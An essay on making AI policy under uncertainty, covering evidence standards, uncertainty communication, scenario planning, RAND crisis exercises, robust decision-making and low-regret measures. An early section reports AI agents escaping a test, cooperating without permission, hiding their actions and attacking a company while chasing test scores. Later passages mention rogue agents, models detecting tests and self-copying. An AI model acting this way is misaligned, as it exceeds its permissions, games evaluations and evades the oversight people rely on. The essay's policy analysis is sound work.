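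Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is essential but argued that demanding a lot of it before regulating tends to favour inaction. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades asking for more proof while harm continued.

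Tobacco is an imperfect comparison because its makers had evidence of harm and hid it, whereas nobody has evidence about superintelligence, because none exists. Neither side can settle the matter by citing how rarely past warnings proved false. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as registering advanced models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and allowing outside audits, rather than use uncertainty to justify a ban. California's experts reached much the same conclusion. Such rules do not require agreement on the probability of extinction.

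### What the break-in changed

The incidents of 2026 settled one part of this dispute. AI agents escaped a test, cooperated without permission, hid what they were doing and attacked a real company, which a sceptic could previously have called speculative. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had containment failures. Legislators who want rules on isolating and monitoring agents can now cite these incidents rather than thought experiments.

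The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, and they seem to have been trying to improve their test scores. People discovered the attack and stopped it. To disempower humanity, a system would need to keep control for a long time while people tried to take it back, and the incident does not show that current models can do that.

How much the break-in should change someone's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI depends on how surprising it was. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance of happening if AI is on course to cause extinction, and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who started at 3 per cent should then move to about 5 per cent, and someone who started at 0.38 per cent should move to about 0.7 per cent. They would still disagree nearly as much as before. People who found the break-in more surprising than this should revise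 their estimates more, but only if they thought it much more likely to happen if AI is on course to cause extinction.

Reports of such incidents also depend on who chooses to disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs, and METR was able to investigate the largest. A company with no such disclosures may have safer models or may have said less. This bias, which worried Casper and colleagues, could make the most open companies look the most dangerous.

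### The case for doing less

On 14 September, two days after the AI executives asked for a slower pace, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Companies do sometimes ask for regulation that suits them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. Legislators should therefore check whether a rule that Anthropic or OpenAI supports would mainly burden smaller competitors. But self-interest does not explain why a researcher would resign over the danger, and the danger could be real even if the companies warning about it stand to benefit.

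Calling the risk a "hoax" implies that its probability is close to zero and that the people warning of it know this. Trump offered no evidence for either claim. At the United Nations a week later, he said that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general, because he had told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying that "artificial" sounds fake. He probably meant the same thing when he said, the same day, that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If federal documents follow his instruction, a future ban on superintelligence could use nearly the same term that the government uses for ordinary AI, such as spam filters.

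There are better arguments for holding back. A ban in one country could move research to places with weaker rules, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A pause would also delay the medical advances Casar hopes for, and some patients would die waiting. A badly written law can be hard to repeal, and if it did obvious harm, it might discredit better ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

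These are good objections to a broad ban with 20-year sentences. They are much weaker objections to requiring audits, incident reports or a working off-switch, which would cost the largest companies little and would not stop them from developing AI. Opponents of all regulation would have to explain why even these measures should wait.

In June Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share their most advanced models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Officials can then look for problems before the public uses a model. The process might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began while OpenAI was still running its own tests.

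## Safeguards for authors, advisers and decision-makers

Before a speculative paper affects a law, an adviser has usually condensed it or compared it with other work, and a minister or legislator has decided what to do. Authors, advisers and decision-makers each need their own safeguards, because an author cannot stop a politician who only wants a justification, and even careful politicians cannot allow for assumptions that were never stated in the paper.

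### Conditions that survive quotation

Authors can put the main conditions in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. Bostrom put the slogan in his abstract and the disclaimers in the last pages of his paper. He could have written that if only people alive now count, and if safety research speeds up once AGI exists, developers should be swift to harbor and slow to berth. This version is clumsier, but a blogger who copied it would have included the assumptions.

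The best evidence for this advice comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses fixed phrases for probabilities. "Very likely" means more than 90 per cent and "unlikely" means less than 33 per cent, and every report includes a table of these meanings. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) reports a test of these phrases in 24 countries. Almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences and estimated the probability that each one conveyed (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One group had the table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

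In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Their answers were more accurate, and varied less between languages, when the sentence included the numbers. An author who states a condition on one page and the result on another similarly expects readers to connect the two, though the experiment tested probabilities rather than assumptions.

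Some of the confusion came from the IPCC's choice of ranges. Budescu and other researchers based new ranges on how Americans ordinarily use the probability terms. About 40 per cent of British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, told Verma, Howgego and Padma that he saw no reason for change, because officials from 195 countries had understood the wording and none had seriously objected. But officials who misunderstood a phrase would have had no reason to object to it. A better defence would be that the experiment tested members of the public, and officials might read the phrases differently.

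### Ranges and trust

Authors may leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, people read about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and some read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

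Average trust in the number was 4.52 when no uncertainty was stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The drop for the range was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers combined their experiments, ranges did slightly reduce trust in the number, but they had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty either.

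An author can give a range without losing much trust, but readers may not notice how wide it is. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, people thought a number was about equally uncertain whether its range was halved or doubled. This matters for AI forecasts, where one expert's range might cover three years and another's thirty. The experiments also used figures that statisticians can measure, whereas a range for the arrival of AGI is a summary of opinions.

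Officials have similar trouble interpreting ranges. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed government officials, aid workers and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops, and showed them results from studies of aid programmes with confidence intervals of varying width. Participants paid too little attention to the width and were overconfident. The range in which they were 95 per cent sure the true effect lay was 31 per cent narrower than it should have been. The researchers did not clearly do better than the officials.

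Participants did better when they saw each study's size instead of the equivalent interval. An AI forecaster has no such sample, but could report how many experts gave an estimate and how many of them disagreed by more than ten years.

### Several futures, with their assumptions

An author who publishes a single scenario invites readers to treat it as a prediction. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings and a list of assumptions. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer dominates. One of them, Plateau, assumes that companies run out of good training data and that progress has stalled by late 2026. AI was still improving quickly in late 2026, so an official can see that the assumption about stalled progress failed without guessing what the authors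 meant.

Britain's Government Office for Science did something similar in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For its original set, in 2023, it chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. The 2026 version has six uncertainties. It opens with the words "This is not a statement of policy" and describes the scenarios as tools for testing policies.

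The advisers also declined to estimate how likely each scenario was. This avoids false precision, but a department deciding how much to spend on preparing for a loss of control still needs some idea of its probability. Without one, officials may treat all five scenarios as equally likely or plan for the one they find most comfortable. The advisers say the scenarios are not predictions, but the document also contains forecasts, for example that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Separate headings for scenarios, forecasts and recommendations would make it harder to quote one as another.

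There is some evidence, though not much, that scenarios change decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose a strategy for managing a fishery. Those who received scenarios were more likely than those who received forecasts to choose strategies that worked across the whole range of possibilities, largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement. All three used students, and the two that measured confidence reached opposite conclusions.

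### Advocates and brokers

An adviser who receives a paper has to decide whether to present its conclusion alone or alongside others. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished these approaches in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate argues for one option, while an honest broker tries to widen the choice or make it clearer. Pielke also described experts who only publish their findings and experts who only answer factual questions, but he thought these roles unsuitable when people disagree about values and the facts are uncertain, as is the case with AI.

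Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to experts who present the policy they prefer as if science required it. The commission that asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI openly advocated one policy. An honest broker, in Pielke's sense, would have compared the project with export controls, audits, a treaty and leaving AGI development to companies, and described the costs and likely side effects of each.

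A list of options does not guarantee a real choice. Sencer gave President Ford four options for swine flu, but Ford's aides felt he could not refuse the one Sencer recommended. A broker must also choose which options to list, and may leave out a ban because it seems extreme or inaction because it seems irresponsible. Pielke thought committees with varied members usually did this better than individuals. That is plausible, though a committee can agree too easily, as Ford's scientists did.

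### Rules for using models

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020) sets out rules for modellers and the people who use their work. Saltelli, Bammer, Pielke and 19 others wrote it early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians were presenting their policies as dictated by science. They asked modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about the values behind a model, consider the effects a published number might have, and admit what they do not know.

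Testing assumptions properly means changing all the uncertain inputs at once. In Binder's model of when to launch superintelligence, for example, suppose the yearly background risk to humanity could be from 0.01 to 1 per cent, and research could remove from 1 to 50 per cent of the remaining AI risk each year. If an analyst starts from middling values of 0.1 and 10 per cent and changes one input at a time, the best level of AI risk at launch ranges from about 0.1 to 9 per cent. Changing both together widens the range to about 0.01 to 50 per cent. A minister who saw only the first range would think the model far more informative than it is.

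A more complicated model would not solve this problem. The US government used 286 smaller models with thousands of inputs to assess a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Yet the time water would take to seep down to the waste, a crucial quantity, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. Adding detail to a model of AI risk would not help either if nobody knows how quickly safety research works.

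Saltelli and colleagues also warn that exact numbers can hide uncertainty. British modellers estimated that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people if the government did nothing. Their own limited test, which varied only one input, gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Saltelli and colleagues praise the American official Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that there was "no number-answer" to a question. That is sometimes the right reply, but the swine flu affair showed how badly an official can guess when advisers give no number. An adviser who has no defensible number should still say whether experts' guesses are closer to 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

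Saltelli and colleagues support their rules with examples but do not test whether officials who follow them make better decisions. Someone who dislikes a model's conclusion can also keep demanding more tests, so an adviser should stop testing once no plausible change in the inputs would alter the decision.

### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's senior security advisers, with a facilitator as national security adviser. They have to recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

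In the first half of the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. Because they could hardly do both, they asked for a faster way to trace such attacks. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

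The exercise is useful because it shows what officials would need before they know what they are dealing with. But it cannot show how likely the crisis is, because its designers took the crisis as given. Players facing a rogue AI will naturally ask for ways to fight one, and they might have ranked those requests lower if they had also had to fund hospitals. Smith and colleagues report on only four runs and write that judging which policies are best would require many more. About two-thirds of the 50 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

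RAND has since expanded the programme. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. More exercises will show which requests recur, but not whether they would work. Officials also may not act on them, just as they did not act on the Pentagon's 1964 war games about Vietnam.

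### Writing out what happens next

A less demanding test needs only a writer and some critics. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible scenario in which it improves the world. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether any company or government could benefit from acting differently. A treaty that works only if every country ignores its incentives will look weak when the writer has to describe how those countries behave in its second year.

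The group found a fault in its own plan this way. The plan was for America and China to agree to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology needed did not exist. Earlier in the story, it added a crash programme to develop that technology, and it gave this work a higher priority in its actual recommendations.

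The method also exposes goals that lack a plan for what to do after achieving them. The writer Gwern asked what America would do with a one-year lead after winning a race to AGI: hack Chinese laboratories, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy the economic growth? The commission called for a race to AGI without answering this question.

AI Futures Project admits that a writer can become too confident in a story after working out its details, and that readers may argue about trivial details. It suggests testing proposals against several stories and giving busy officials a short list of the main ideas. One reader of its post pointed out that a writer can also assume somebody has the authority to order a pause when nobody does. A proposal that works in several stories can still be bad, since a determined author can usually imagine a future in which it succeeds.

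### A policy that is never the best

Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed, starts with the possible policies, whereas officials often start by deciding which future is most likely and then plan for it. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the method's purpose is to make better decisions without better predictions. Analysts use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify what the futures in which it fails have in common, and look for changes that would protect it.

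The example below shows how a robust choice can differ from the best choice under one forecast. The scores are invented, and higher is better. The figure in brackets is the regret, which the course notes *Lecture 04* (2025) define as the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. "Prepare" means audits, incident reports and a tested way to shut models down.

| Policy | AI progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
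|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 50 (0) | 60 (0) | −100 (140) | 140 |
| Prepare | 45 (5) | 55 (5) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Ban advanced AI | 0 (50) | −20 (80) | 40 (0) | 80 |

An official who is sure that progress will continue should choose no new rules, and one who is sure that it will take off should choose a ban. Preparing is not the best policy in any one future, but it has the smallest worst-case regret of the three, meaning the most it can fall short of the best policy for the future that occurs.

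It also suits people who disagree about the odds. If the first two futures are equally likely, preparing has the highest average score whenever the chance of a take-off is between about 5 and 60 per cent. A senator who puts it at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 50 can therefore vote for the same bill. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this approach for AI because plans that depend on a forecast tend to fail when people cannot agree on the forecast or when they agree on one that turns out wrong.

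The method is reliable only if the scores are. Water agencies have used it with models based on long records of river flow, but no such records exist for superintelligence. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a LessWrong post that proposes applying similar methods to AI, calls most existing AI scenarios more illustrative than comprehensive. Choosing the smallest regret also ignores probability. If someone enters a large enough loss for extinction, the method will select the ban however unlikely a take-off is, which repeats the mistake in Cheney's one percent doctrine. Officials should therefore check the result against a range of probabilities, as in the example of the two senators.

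### Promises and expiry dates

An official who chooses to prepare still has to decide when to do more. An if-then commitment settles this in advance, as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about whether its condition will ever be met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies under which they must strengthen their safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of danger.

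Mengesha finds these policies useful but too narrow. Each company watches for a few separate kinds of danger, and none has a clear plan for a model that copies itself onto outside computers but cannot improve itself. Anthropic has also proposed that a developer could lower its safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. That may be realistic, but it would let the least careful company weaken the others' commitments.

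Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a set of imagined crises. Each filer would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry would show, for example, when two companies were each relying on the other to shut down first. It would not help with a crisis that nobody had imagined, and companies might write vague plans to protect their bonds.

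The trigger also has to measure the right thing. The falling forecasts of ozone loss in the early 1980s, for example, would have been a poor trigger. An AI model might do badly on a test because the test is poor, or because the model detects that it is being tested.

An expiry date ends a measure unless somebody renews it. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed end. A two-year pause that ended unless Congress voted to extend it would force legislators to look at the evidence again. But renewal can become routine. Congress gave 16 powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. If Congress is deadlocked, an expiry date can also remove a protection while it is still needed. Expiry dates suit a pause better than a duty to report accidents, which there is little reason to end.

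### Measures worth having anyway

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, looked in 2026 for measures that would be worth having even if the feared danger never arrived. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were concerned with AI that automates AI research. They thought this might speed up progress with little warning, but were unsure how dangerous it would be or whether deliberately slowing it would do more good than harm. They set five criteria for any measure:

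- It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely.
- It should not put more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

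The AI Kill Switch Act meets these criteria fairly well. The Sanders–Casar bill meets them poorly because it would have large downsides if superintelligence turned out to be far off. Fist and colleagues apply the criteria carefully to their own ideas about openness. They want companies to publish more about how AI progress works, but would legally require disclosure only on risk management, including incidents and whistleblower protections.

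But people can disagree about which measures are low-regret. One of the institute's seven areas for action is extending America's lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. Hendrycks and colleagues would worry that China might respond to a bid for a decisive lead with sabotage. If they are right, that measure could be very harmful, and calling it low-regret would hide a disputed forecast about how China would react.

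### If the danger arrives quickly

People who expect AI to improve very suddenly object that these safeguards are too weak. They argue that low-regret measures have few downsides partly because they do not stop anyone from building dangerous systems, and that a government that waits for evidence may get it too late. AI Futures Project uses the example of a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, a company speeds up its research fiftyfold with an AI it does not trust, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect what happens next, because there might be no courts left to hear the case.

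Mengesha notes that nuclear regulators and health agencies built up their ability to cooperate over decades, often after disasters. If AI accidents become more severe and leave less time to respond, governments cannot safely learn in the same way. Players in RAND's exercise likewise thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once rogue agents had spread as widely as in the scenario.

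Fist and colleagues reply that preparation makes stronger action possible. If automated research became too risky, they would want companies to move resources from the most dangerous work to safer uses. They think this would be impossible unless the government had first learned to measure the danger. A treaty would also need tools for checking compliance, which take time to build.

Governments can also agree in advance on what would trigger a response and what that response would be. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double about every five months. If Congress took 20 months to pass a law after a warning, those capabilities would grow 16-fold, so the warning would have to come when they were at a sixteenth of the level Congress feared. If the law had already passed and officials needed only a month to enforce it, capabilities would grow by about 15 per cent.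 Agreeing on the response beforehand therefore lets a government wait for much better evidence. This approach would still fail if progress suddenly became much faster, or if a company hid what its internal models could do.

Some strong measures are also easier to undo than others. A government could briefly pause the largest training runs on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent ban, just as Ford could have ordered the vaccine without deciding to use it. The pause would still have drawbacks, and rivals abroad might not join it.

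These replies fail if preparation would be nearly useless in a take-off. If preparation scored −90 in that future instead of 0, it would no longer have the highest average score at any probability of a take-off. If the other two futures were equally likely, an official should then choose no new rules when the chance of a take-off is below about 32 per cent, and a ban when it is higher. Supporters of an immediate ban therefore need to show that the danger is serious, that preparation would fail and that a ban would work.
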